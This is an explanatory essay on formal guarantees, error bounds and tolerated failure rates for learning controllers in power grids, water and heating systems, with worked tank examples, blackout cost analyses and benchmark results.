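# Formal guarantees and error bounds for adaptive learning controllers in critical infrastructure

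## What learning controllers do in critical infrastructure, and what a guarantee says

Power grids, waterworks and heating networks run largely under automatic control. Sensors measure a voltage, pressure or temperature, and a computer compares the measurement with the value operators want and adjusts the setting of a pump, valve, switch or generator. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that turns measurements into settings. A learning controller instead uses a rule that a computer has fitted to data or found by trial and error in a simulator, and an adaptive controller keeps changing its parameters while it operates. A formal guarantee is a proved statement that such a system will have some property, either in every case within stated assumptions or with at least a stated probability.

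### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a water tank, a feeder (the line that brings power to a district) or a whole grid. The plant's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as the level in each tank. A command is whatever the controller sets, for instance a pump speed. Outside influences that also move the state, like water demand or a cloud passing over a solar park, are disturbances. With x for the state, u for the command and w for the disturbance, Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, write the step from one moment to the next essentially as

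x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

where f stands for the physics of the plant. Machine-learning researchers tend to write the same step differently, as Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point out: they use a probability distribution over next states, where control theorists take a deterministic function and add a disturbance. This looks like a quibble about notation, but it shapes what people go on to prove. A disturbance with known limits invites a statement about the worst case, and a distribution invites a statement about likelihood.

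A pump on a timer runs in open loop because the water level doesn't affect when it switches. In a closed loop, the controller reads the state x(t) and picks the next command u(t) using a rule called the policy, written u(t) = π(x(t)). Each command changes the state on which the next command depends. Small errors can cancel out or build up over the following steps, and it is impossible to tell which from the controller alone. A proof about the controller's outputs is therefore only part of a proof about the closed loop.

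### Layers of control

A real installation has many such loops, arranged in layers. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, describes the usual arrangement as a five-level hierarchy. Sensors, relays and actuators are at the bottom. The second level consists of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that read the sensors and drive the equipment. The third is the software people use to supervise the site, and the top two are data storage and production planning.

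PID controllers do most of the fast regulation, near the bottom of the control hierarchy. They compute a command from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Supervisory control works more slowly and sets targets for the fast loops, such as which boiler runs or how warm the supply water should be. Protection is separate from both. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line, or a float switch that cuts the pump when a tank is nearly full, acts regardless of the controller's commands, and engineers rate it by how often it may fail. Human operators monitor all of this and can usually take manual control.

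Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four roles for machine learning in the control stack: a learned program can tune an existing PID loop, replace it, work together with a model-based optimiser, or send setpoints and schedules down from the supervisory layer. The choice matters a good deal for a proof. A program that can only choose between two boiler temperatures can do less damage than one that drives the valve directly. But the plant that a supervisory program controls includes all the local controllers beneath it, and manufacturers often do not disclose how those work.

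### How a controller learns

Most of the learning controllers discussed here use reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, tries commands in a simulator or on recorded data and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. The designer chooses what the reward contains, which for a heating network might be fuel cost combined with penalties for water that is too cold and for switching machines on too often. If the penalty for cold water is small enough relative to the cost of gas, a policy that occasionally delivers cold water can have the highest reward, which is one reason why good training results do not amount to a safety argument.

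The policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. Each neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. With ReLU neurons the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs splits into regions and the output is a linear formula within each one. A small network has a handful of regions, but a large one can have far more than any computer could list, which causes much of the difficulty in proving things about networks.

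After training, an engineer can fix all the weights and install the result as a frozen controller. However complicated it is, it remains the same function, so a proof about it continues to apply. An adaptive controller changes its parameters during operation in response to measurements, so a proof has to cover every controller it might become. Adaptive control is much older than modern machine learning. Matni and colleagues trace an early application to the aircraft autopilots of the 1950s, which had to cope with dynamics that changed with altitude and speed. They distinguish it from automatic tuning, in which a procedure sets the parameters once and then stops. Vendors may use the phrase "learns from your data" for either kind of product.

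### Where learning controllers run

In *Load-Bearing*, a policy paper on American infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that critical sectors increasingly rely on AI for core operations, and that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry". The documented cases of learned programs giving commands to infrastructure are narrower than this, though it may well describe where things are heading. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reviews reinforcement learning for buildings, traffic, railways and river flow, and finds that most studies were done only in simulation.

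Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission network, is one of the clearest grid cases. Generation and consumption must balance at every moment to hold the frequency at 50 hertz, and Swissgrid corrects deviations by activating control energy, power that suppliers keep ready for the purpose. In *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on the company's blog, Steiner describes how a tool that used to advise operators became an autopilot that activates this energy by itself. It went into live operation between January and May 2025. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the tool first uses the reserves that operators used to request manually and saves the fast automatic ones for critical situations. Swissgrid's *Applied AI and Data* identifies one learned part, a forecast of how much control energy the grid will need.

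Swissgrid (2026) reported that activations of secondary (automatic) control energy fell 22 percent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and credited the tool with part of the fall. The size of the tool's contribution is unclear because market participants' solar forecasts also improved. Operators still check the results regularly.

Other grid tools only give advice. The Dutch-German operator TenneT has a system called GridOptions in its control room, which *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* classes among tools that remain in assistance mode, where a person decides. Topology control means switching lines and substation connections so that power takes a different path. It has attracted a lot of reinforcement learning research, partly because the French operator RTE and its collaborators set up open competitions for it, as *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026)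 recounts. An open-source project that grew out of that work has agents that recommend switching actions and changes in generation to relieve congested lines. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the project at the sandbox stage and says that its agents are trained and validated in a simulator and that its planned uses include voltage control.

Learned voltage control is mostly a research subject so far. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) notes that most existing approaches have no explicit safety mechanism during training, which could lead to unsafe voltages in a real network. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) points out that grid controllers in general must perform well in rare but critical contingencies, for which data are scarce. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a new benchmark suite for such controllers, cautions that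 a strong score does not guarantee safe operation on a real grid.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a trial of a learning controller on the high-temperature heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes the controller picks one of three settings for each of these four devices. It works at the supervisory level, so the PLC still sequences pumps and valves and regulates temperatures. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank leaves its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C in production mode, the old rule-based controller takes over until it returns to that range.

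Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller outperformed the rule-based one, with operating costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 and a supply temperature shortfall of 0.9 K against 1.1 K. In three days on the real network, it did worse on both measures, with costs of 8.6 cents against 8.3 and a shortfall of 3.5 K against 1.1 K. The exact ratio should not carry much weight, because the trial was very short and the runs started from different temperatures. Still, the learned controller lost its advantage on the real plant even though the researchers had calibrated their simulator on measurements from it. It also behaved oddly in both settings, leaving one of the heat and power units off the whole time and repeatedly switching the store between charging and discharging. The controller did not learn during operation, which the researchers leave to future work because it would need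 methods for exploring safely.

The best-known water case, and a more adaptive one, is in Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* (2020) describes the plan to build a small treatment plant inside the town's existing one and try reinforcement learning there. According to Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations*, the system adjusts chemical dosing throughout the day as conditions change. The article lists possible gains of 13 percent less chemical use and 15 percent less water wasted in cleaning the filters, but it is a promotional summary and gives no error rates.

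The published research from the same site is more modest. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses over two years of records from 480 sensor channels, and its agent only predicts sensor readings and takes no actions. The researchers had no simulator of the plant, and two of the neural networks they trained to imitate it tended to break down after 50 to 100 steps when predicting some sensors, which is under two minutes at one reading per second. Simpler models that replay the most similar stretches of past data held up better. The plant's behavior also drifts with rainfall, temperature, and the condition of the filters and sensors. Distribution shift, when operating conditions come to differ from those in the training data, is the main reason for wanting a controller that adapts.

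Commercial versions nonetheless exist. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a continuously running agent for dosing, pumping and aeration that adapts over time while operators retain manual control. These are a vendor's claims in the trade press, and they include no proof.

### A water tank to reason about

Real plants are too large to work through on paper, so an invented one will serve from here on. A tank supplies a small town, and a controller sets its pump once an hour. The level h, in metres, follows

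h(t+1) = h(t) + θu(t) − d(t)

The command u runs from 0 (pump off) to 1 (full power). At full power, the pump raises the level by θ metres an hour. Its effectiveness θ is between 0.8 and 1.0, depending on wear. Demand d lowers the level by 0.2 to 0.6 metres an hour. The safe set is the range of levels h that the operators allow, 1 ≤ h ≤ 5 metres.

Suppose that training has produced the policy

u = ReLU(2 − 0.5h) − ReLU(1 − 0.5h)

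which is a neural network with two neurons. Below 2 metres both are active, the terms in h cancel, and the pump runs at full power. Between 2 and 4 metres only the first is active, so the command is 2 − 0.5h. Above 4 metres both give 0 and the pump stops. The network therefore equals the line 2 − 0.5h, cut off at 0 and 1. At a level of 3 metres it commands half power. With θ = 0.9 and a demand of 0.4, the level an hour later is 3 + 0.45 − 0.4 = 3.05 metres.

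This controller is frozen. An adaptive version might estimate θ from how far the level rose each hour and change the 2 and the 0.5 to suit a worn pump.

### What a guarantee contains

Nearly every guarantee for such a system fits one template:

For all starting states in X and all disturbances in W, under assumptions A, property P holds with error at most ε.

For the tank, X could be the levels from 2 to 4 metres, and W could be every sequence of hourly demands between 0.2 and 0.6. A would be the assumptions that the level equation is right, that θ stays between 0.8 and 1.0, that the sensor reads correctly and that the pump carries out its commands. P would be the property that the level stays in the safe set, and ε would be the furthest the level may stray outside it, here zero. In the probabilistic version, under A, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

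The assumptions deserve the most suspicion. If a main bursts and demand reaches 0.9, a theorem about demands up to 0.6 is still true but no longer applies. Checking A is empirical work and can be hard even on a well-instrumented plant. The simulator for the Darmstadt heating network matched measured electrical energy to within 6 percent and gas to within 5 percent over two days. Yet several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining model or measurement error. A proof that used this simulator as its f would have to account for that error.

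Guarantees also differ in the kind of assurance P gives. A worst-case guarantee covers every disturbance in W, including sequences that may never occur. It requires hard limits on the disturbances but no probabilities, and if those limits are wide, it may be impossible to prove anything.

A probabilistic guarantee allows rare failures and has to specify what the probability refers to. It may be the chance of a bad day given random demand, or the chance that the test data happened to be misleading. The unit of time also matters. If the tank's level is safe in any given hour with probability 0.999, the town can still expect almost nine unsafe hours a year on average.

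Stability guarantees describe a system's long-run behaviour. Vernade and colleagues define a target state as stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. With θ fixed at 0.9 and demand at 0.4, the tank's level settles at about 3.11 metres, and from any starting level between 2 and 4 metres, its distance from that value shrinks by 45 percent each hour. But convergence alone does not limit how far a system may swing before it settles, so another controller could be proven to converge and still let the tank overflow on the way.

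Regret, the usual performance measure in online learning theory, is the total cost of a learning controller over T steps minus the cost of the best controller that someone with full knowledge of the plant could have used. For plants with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Matni and colleagues survey methods whose regret grows in proportion to √T. The excess cost per step then falls like 1/√T, so the controller's average performance approaches that of the best one. A bound of this type holds after any finite amount of data, whereas classical adaptive control theory mostly described what happens as time goes to infinity. But a controller with a low average cost can still have rare, severe failures. If an hour with an empty tank counts as 1 unit of cost, one such hour in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the average, even though that hour could be serious for a hospital supplied by the tank.

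### Two meanings of "tighter"

People who ask for tighter error bounds on infrastructure may want a smaller tolerance, which is the largest error or failure rate the application permits, or a computed bound closer to the true worst case. The consequences of failure determine the tolerance. The computed bound depends on the mathematics and the available computing time, so reducing the tolerance does not bring the bound closer to the true worst case.

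The tank example shows that a bound can be correct but loose. When the level is 3 metres, the command u is 0.5. Over the next hour, the pump adds between 0.4 and 0.5 metres and demand removes between 0.2 and 0.6, so the next level lies between 2.8 and 3.3 metres, a change of at most 0.3. That bound is exact. A cruder method that ignores the link between level and command allows any u from 0 to 1. It places the next level between 2.4 and 3.8 metres, a change of at most 0.8. This bound is also correct, since the level never leaves that range, but it is looser than necessary.

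If the water company tolerates a change of 1 metre an hour, both calculations prove that the controller complies. If it lowers the tolerance to 0.5 metres, the controller still complies, but the crude method can no longer show it because its bound is still 0.8. At a tolerance of 0.25 metres, no method can prove compliance, because the level can rise by 0.3 metres, and somebody has to change the controller. With two neurons, it is easy to tell whether the calculation or the controller is at fault. For a network with thousands of neurons, the true worst case is generally unknown, so an engineer who gets a bound above the tolerance is unsure which of the two to fix.

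## Why catastrophic costs shrink the tolerated error

How much error is tolerable in a controller depends on the damage its failures can do, which in infrastructure can be severe. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a utility with a bank, where an AI model's failure might mean an unneeded fraud alert. Banks can fail in worse ways, but the argument for very small tolerances starts from this contrast.

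A failure rate that looks excellent on a research benchmark can be far too high for a power grid if four premises hold. First, some infrastructure failures are very expensive or impossible to undo. Second, a controller acts all the time, so a small chance of error at each decision adds up. Third, a failure can spread through a network or recur at every site that runs the same model. Fourth, errors are most likely in rare, stressed conditions, when they also do the most damage. On a benchmark, a failed episode wastes only a few seconds of computing, and the researcher restarts it.

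### Two blackouts and what they cost

No learning controller caused either of the two blackouts described here. The blackouts show how much a grid failure can cost and how quickly it can spread, but not how often learning controllers fail.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States 4 to 10 billion dollars in total. Canada's gross domestic product fell 0.7 percent in August.

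At 15:05 that afternoon, the grid was within its limits and could have withstood any one of more than 800 faults. But the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had not studied how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to unstable voltages. Its main monitoring and alarm system had failed, the company had no backup, and its staff did not recognise that the grid was deteriorating. It had also let trees grow too close to its lines, which put three 345-kilovolt lines out of service in less than an hour. Soon after 16:05 the failures began to cascade, and by 16:11 the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

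The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal was faster. It began with high voltage, which grid operators control largely through reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the power they generated, so when they reduced their output, the voltage rose. Generators then disconnected to protect themselves. Each disconnection left less equipment absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators.

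More than 50 million people lost electricity on 28 April 2025, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The first large group of generators, 355 megawatts near Granada, disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16, and 928 more within the next two seconds. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada generators. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and attributes it to many interacting factors.

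The blackout's cost is much less certain, with the highest estimate about eleven times the lowest. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimates less than 400 million euros for Spain, using the bank's own data on card payments and cash withdrawals and counting only household consumption. Spain's economy minister gave a preliminary upper limit of 800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). The business lobby CEOE estimated 1.6 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Some bank analysts expected 2.25 to 4.5 billion, according to El País figures cited in Ghana News Agency's *Business group says power outage in Spain caused €1.6bn in damages* (2025).

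The estimates differ partly in what they count and partly in how much of the loss they treat as only a delay. CaixaBank Research found that more than half of the missing spending came back within two days. Spain's tax agency, the Agencia Tributaria, also saw unusually high sales on the day after the blackout. Its analysis, *The April 28 blackout in daily sales*, warns that any estimate depends on a guess about what sales would have been without the blackout. The arithmetic below uses 1 billion euros, a round figure within the range.

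Some of the harm was permanent. Insurance Journal mentions damaged industrial ovens, and people probably died. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95 percent interval of −35 to 330, so the total alone does not rule out zero. For people aged 65 to 84, however, it estimated 94, with an interval of 63 to 125. A later analysis, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimates about 167 deaths, of which only seven are officially confirmed. For New York City in 2003, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites about 90 excess deaths, an increase of 28 percent. These figures are differences between observed and expected deaths and do not identify who died because of the blackout,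 but they make it hard to treat a blackout as a purely financial loss.

### Small error rates add up

Suppose that a controller makes n decisions a year and has a probability p of a dangerous error at each one. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to n × p when that product is small. The tank controller from the previous section makes one decision an hour, or 8,760 a year. The heating controller in Darmstadt decided every three minutes, which would be 175,200 decisions a year. With p at one in a million, the chance of at least one dangerous error in a year is about 0.9 percent for the tank and 16 percent for the heating network. A test of 1,000 decisions would almost certainly find no errors in either.

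This formula is too pessimistic in one way, because a closed loop can correct an isolated error. Say the tank is at 3 metres and the controller wrongly runs the pump at full power for an hour. Even with the strongest pump and the lowest water demand, the level only reaches 3.8 metres, and the controller can then stop the pump. Only a third wrong hour in a row would take the level past the 5-metre limit, to 5.4 metres. If each hour goes wrong independently with probability 1 in 1,000, the chance that three given hours all go wrong is one in a billion.

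But the cause of an error often persists. If the level sensor is stuck at a low reading, an error in the first hour makes errors in the next two almost certain, and the chance of an overflow is back near 1 in 1,000. The per-decision error rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't predict from that rate alone how often the tank will overflow.

### Failures that spread and failures that repeat

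In Spain, each generator that disconnected made further disconnections more likely, so a local fault caused losses far beyond the equipment where it began. In the wrong conditions, a controller with authority over one substation can start a cascade of failures that reaches a thousand kilometres away.

Running the same model at many sites creates a separate problem, one more specific to software. Suppose a region has 100 sites, each with a learned controller that fails dangerously once in 1,000 years on average. If the failures are independent, the region has about one every ten years, nearly always at a single site. If each costs 100,000 euros, the expected loss is 10,000 euros a year. If instead all 100 sites run the same model and one kind of weather triggers the same flaw in all of them, the average number of site failures per year is unchanged, but all 100 sites fail together, once every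 1,000 years on average. If that causes a blackout costing 1 billion euros, the expected loss is 1 million euros a year, a hundred times more.

Real copies would rarely all fail at once, since they operate under different local conditions, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. In the Iberian blackout, many separate devices responded together without any AI. Spanish rules at the time let renewable plants run with a fixed proportion between generated power and absorbed reactive power. When about 500 megawatts of large renewable generation reduced its output, absorption therefore fell at many plants together. Power Magazine also describes small rooftop solar systems tripping as the voltage rose. There were thousands of these systems, and similar protection made them respond similarly.

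### Errors concentrate in stressed conditions

A controller's average error rate can be much lower than its error rate when the system is under stress. Suppose a grid is under stress 0.1 percent of the time, about nine hours a year, and its controller errs once in a million normal hours and once in 100 stressed ones. The average is then about 1.1 errors per 100,000 hours, and 91 percent of the errors occur during the stressed hours. Reserves are low and lines are near their limits at such times, so an error also does more damage than usual.

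Both blackouts fit this pattern. In Ohio, the trouble came after several faults in an area whose weaknesses FirstEnergy had not studied. In Spain, operators had spent part of the previous half hour damping oscillations, which are swings in power and voltage that travel across the grid. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) explains that they followed established procedures, which worked against the oscillations but worsened the high voltage that was developing at the same time.

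For learning controllers, this premise has less direct evidence than the others. It is very plausible, since data from stressed hours are scarce, but nobody has the years of operating records needed to measure the difference on a real grid.

### The arithmetic of a tolerated rate

The simplest way to turn these costs into a number is to set a limit on the expected loss:

tolerated failure rate = tolerated yearly loss / cost of one failure

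Suppose a grid company will accept an expected loss of 10,000 euros a year from one controller, and the failure it worries about is a blackout costing 1 billion euros. The tolerated rate is 10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻⁵ blackouts a year, or one in 100,000 years. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. On a benchmark where each failed episode wastes one cent of computing, the same budget would allow a million failures a year.

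Estimates of the Iberian blackout's cost range from 400 million to 4.5 billion euros, which lowers the tolerated rate from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about a factor of ten. The tolerated rate depends much more on what the controller can break. If the worst failure of a heating controller wastes 1,000 euros of gas, the same budget allows ten failures a year. Justifying a tiny error rate therefore requires tracing how a wrong command could lead to the expensive outcome, not just calling the system "critical infrastructure".

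Safety engineers already have a scale for such rates in IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Each level applies to a safety function, such as stopping a pump before a tank overflows. The standard limits dangerous failures per hour for functions that operate continuously or more than once a year, and the average probability of failure when needed for those that have to act once a year or less.

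| Level | Continuous or frequent operation: dangerous failures per hour | Occasional operation: probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ an hour is at the strictest end of SIL 4. SIL bands describe a whole function, including its sensor and switch, so software does not have a SIL of its own, but the bands still show how demanding the rate is. The rate is also far too low for anyone to confirm by running the controller and waiting.

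### Independent protection

Engineers might object that nobody would rely on a single controller to prevent a blackout. Relays, float switches and human operators exist because controllers fail, and a program that checks each command can add another safeguard. The controller then only needs to be reliable enough for the whole system to meet the target.

Layer of protection analysis, a common method in chemical plants and other large industrial sites, puts this into numbers. An engineer estimates how often the dangerous situation arises and multiplies by the probability that each protective layer fails to stop it:

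accident rate = rate of controller failures × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

If a single protection layer fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), the controller can fail dangerously at 10⁻² a year, or once a century, while blackouts stay at 10⁻⁵ a year. That is a thousand times the rate allowed without the layer. It equals about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the SIL 1 band. This is a strong objection, and most plants already work this way. It also suggests that the effort spent proving properties of a neural network might be better spent on a simple relay.

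But the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Something that makes the controller fail may also disable its protection, for instance a sensor that both of them use, a loss of auxiliary power or a mistake in a shared model of the plant. Call this probability β, the fraction of demands on which a shared cause disables the protection. If q is the probability that the protection fails for reasons of its own, then

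probability that protection fails = β + (1 − β) × q

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.01, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099. One shared failure in 100 demands therefore makes joint failures about eleven times as frequent. The controller that fails once a century leads to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ blackouts a year, and the expected loss rises from 10,000 to 110,000 euros. To meet the original target, the controller could fail at most about once in 1,100 years, or 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ an hour.

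A better relay that cut q tenfold, to 0.0001, would lower the probability that protection fails only from 0.01099 to 0.0101, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Spending the money on a second sensor would help more.

The same thing can happen at the water tank. Suppose the controller tries to overfill it once in ten years, an operator misses the high-level alarm one time in 10, and the float switch fails one time in 100. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ overflows a year. But if the controller overfills the tank because the level sensor is stuck, and the alarm uses the same sensor, the alarm never sounds. The rate is then 10⁻³ a year, ten times higher, even though every component is as reliable as before.

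A grid that can survive any single fault is safe as long as faults are rare and unrelated, but untrimmed trees caused all three of the 345-kilovolt line outages that led to the 2003 blackout.

In the Iberian blackout, protection worked correctly but did not help, which is a less familiar problem. Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when generation falls short and the grid's frequency drops. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that load shedding on the transmission grid had activated correctly. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes defence plans that activated in both Spain and Portugal but could not stop a blackout driven by overvoltage. A failure probability of 0.001 for such a scheme would apply to the drops in frequency it was designed for, but its probability of failing to stop this blackout was close to 1.

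Relays that protect generators also worsened the cascade by disconnecting them too readily when the grid needed their output. Some had overvoltage thresholds below the limits in the applicable rules, and some tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Red Eléctrica has recommended reviewing these settings.

A learning controller could also change how often protection has to act, for instance by running close to the trip point to save money. Protection that fails once in 1,000 demands is excellent if it acts once a century, but if it has to act ten times a year, it fails about once a century, which is 1,000 times the target rate. Independent protection therefore relaxes the requirement on the controller, often by a lot, but how much depends on evidence about shared causes of failure and how often the new controller calls on the protection.

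### The controller already in place

Another objection is that a learning controller should be compared with whatever runs the plant today, which also fails, rather than with a target of 10⁻⁵ a year. UKERC cites an average of one or two major power outages worldwide each year. If a company rejects a controller for missing a theoretical target, even though it would halve the company's blackouts, customers suffer the blackouts it would have prevented.

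Both investigations partly support this complaint. In 2003 FirstEnergy's staff did not understand the state of their grid. In Spain, operators had to connect shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of that capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that manual switching took too long to bring in the rest. Caution also had a drawback, because the Spanish operator had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants but was still waiting for regulators to approve new requirements when the blackout happened.

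The conflict can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the present control room causes a 1-billion-euro blackout once in 50 years and that a learned controller would cause one in 100 years. The learned controller would reduce the expected loss from 20 million euros a year to 10 million, but its blackout rate of 0.01 a year would miss the target of 10⁻⁵ by a factor of 1,000. On these figures, refusing it for missing the target would be a mistake.

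The comparison is the right one, but the figures are hard to get. The new controller's record consists mostly of ordinary hours, and the blackout rate depends on extraordinary ones. The controller in Darmstadt beat the old rules in simulation and then did worse than them on the real network, where nothing dramatic was going on. If there is some probability r that the new controller has a hidden flaw, and the flaw would cause a blackout every ten years, its expected rate is

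(1 − r) × 0.01 + r × 0.1

This equals the old rate of 0.02 when r = 1/9. So the company should switch if it is confident that the chance of such a flaw is below 11 percent, and otherwise keep the old system. This standard is much easier to meet than one failure in 100,000 years, but it still requires evidence beyond average performance. If 100 sites used the same model, they would all have the flaw.

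A company also has options besides keeping the old system or switching to the learned one. After the blackout, the European panel recommended automatic control of the shunt reactors, which fixed rules can provide. If a simple automatic switch removes most of the delay, the learned controller has to perform better than the switch, and comparing it only with manual operation overstates its benefit. The company can also have the learned controller advise staff first, or let it control only a few commands with limited consequences.

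### Whether expected loss is the right measure

The formula for the tolerated rate treats a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 1 billion euros as equal to a certain loss of 10,000 euros. Many people would reject that, because a company can easily pay 10,000 euros every year but might be bankrupted by losing 1 billion. A region without power also can't use next year's electricity to get through the outage. Deaths are even harder to include. At an assumed 3 million euros per life, the estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain would add about 500 million euros to the cost. That raises the total by half but leaves out most of what people object to about the deaths.

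A company can instead let the tolerated rate fall faster than the cost rises. With a budget of 10,000 euros a year, the simple formula gives a tolerated rate of once in 100 years for a 1-million-euro failure. A 1-billion-euro failure costs 1,000 times more, so its tolerated rate is 1,000 times lower. If the rate falls with the square of the cost, the billion-euro failure's rate must be a million times lower than the million-euro failure's, at 10⁻⁸ a year. That is about 10⁻¹² an hour, roughly a thousand times below the bottom of the SIL 4 band.

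The guidance in IEC 61508 takes another approach, with an example grid that sorts hazards by likelihood and consequence without multiplying the two. A hazard that could kill several people is unacceptable in any circumstances if it is expected more than once in 100,000 years. Below that frequency, the grid still requires further risk reduction unless this is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate. The target of 10⁻⁵ a year is exactly on the boundary, so the calculation in euros is rather lenient by the grid's standard for a blackout with several deaths. But the grid's highest category is "multiple loss of life", so it treats two deaths the same as two hundred.

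The opposite worry is that expected loss gives catastrophe too much weight. Anyone who wants to block a controller can imagine a larger disaster. If the assumed cost is 1 trillion euros, the tolerated rate falls to 10⁻⁸ a year, and no engineer could show that any controller, conventional or learned, meets it. The ordinary benefits, such as lower fuel use or fewer short outages, are visible and certain. The Iberian figures also give this worry some support, since CaixaBank Research estimated the net loss at less than 0.1 percentage points of one quarter's GDP.

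Using documented costs is a reasonable way to guard against inflated estimates. Estimates of the Iberian blackout's cost differ by a factor of about eleven, which changes the target by roughly one safety integrity level. A company that proposes a much higher cost should be able to describe the sequence of failures that would produce it, and should count what its customers lose if the controller stays switched off. It makes more sense to set a separate maximum frequency for deaths and bankruptcy than to choose a price that makes the formula give the desired answer.

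## What benchmark scores and test hours can show

A target such as one blackout in 100,000 years needs supporting evidence. Most published evidence on learned grid controllers consists of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks that researchers use to compare their programs. The scores are useful for comparing training methods. Researchers can also use statistics to estimate failure rates from them, but those rates are far from the strict end of the SIL scale.

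### A month on a simulated grid

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, *RL2Grid*, with several grid operators. It runs on Grid2Op, a simulator from RTE that calculates the power flow on every line of an invented grid in five-minute steps. The grids range from 14 substations and 20 lines to 118 substations and 186 lines. Scheduled maintenance takes lines out of service, and in the harder tasks a program called the opponent also disconnects lines without warning, as a storm might.

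The agent can switch lines and rearrange the connections inside substations or, in a separate set of tasks, change how much power the generators produce. If a line stays overloaded for more than two steps, the simulator disconnects it and its power moves to other lines. The grid collapses when it can no longer meet demand or when part of it splits off. An episode lasts up to a month, about 8,000 steps. The survival rate is the fraction of the month that passes before a collapse, so 1 means the grid ran for the full month.

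On the 14-substation grid, an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 0.74. Two other standard algorithms, SAC and DQN, averaged 0.17 and 0.07. The researchers then added a handwritten rule that stops the agent from acting while every line is below 95 percent capacity. That raised PPO to 0.99 and DQN to 0.86, so DQN with the rule beat PPO without it. A different rule, which restores the original connections once the grid is calm, helped PPO almost as much. The rules also helped on the larger grids, but the agents still failed to keep those grids running for more than days.

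| Grid | PPO alone | With the do-nothing rule | With the restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and sudden outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
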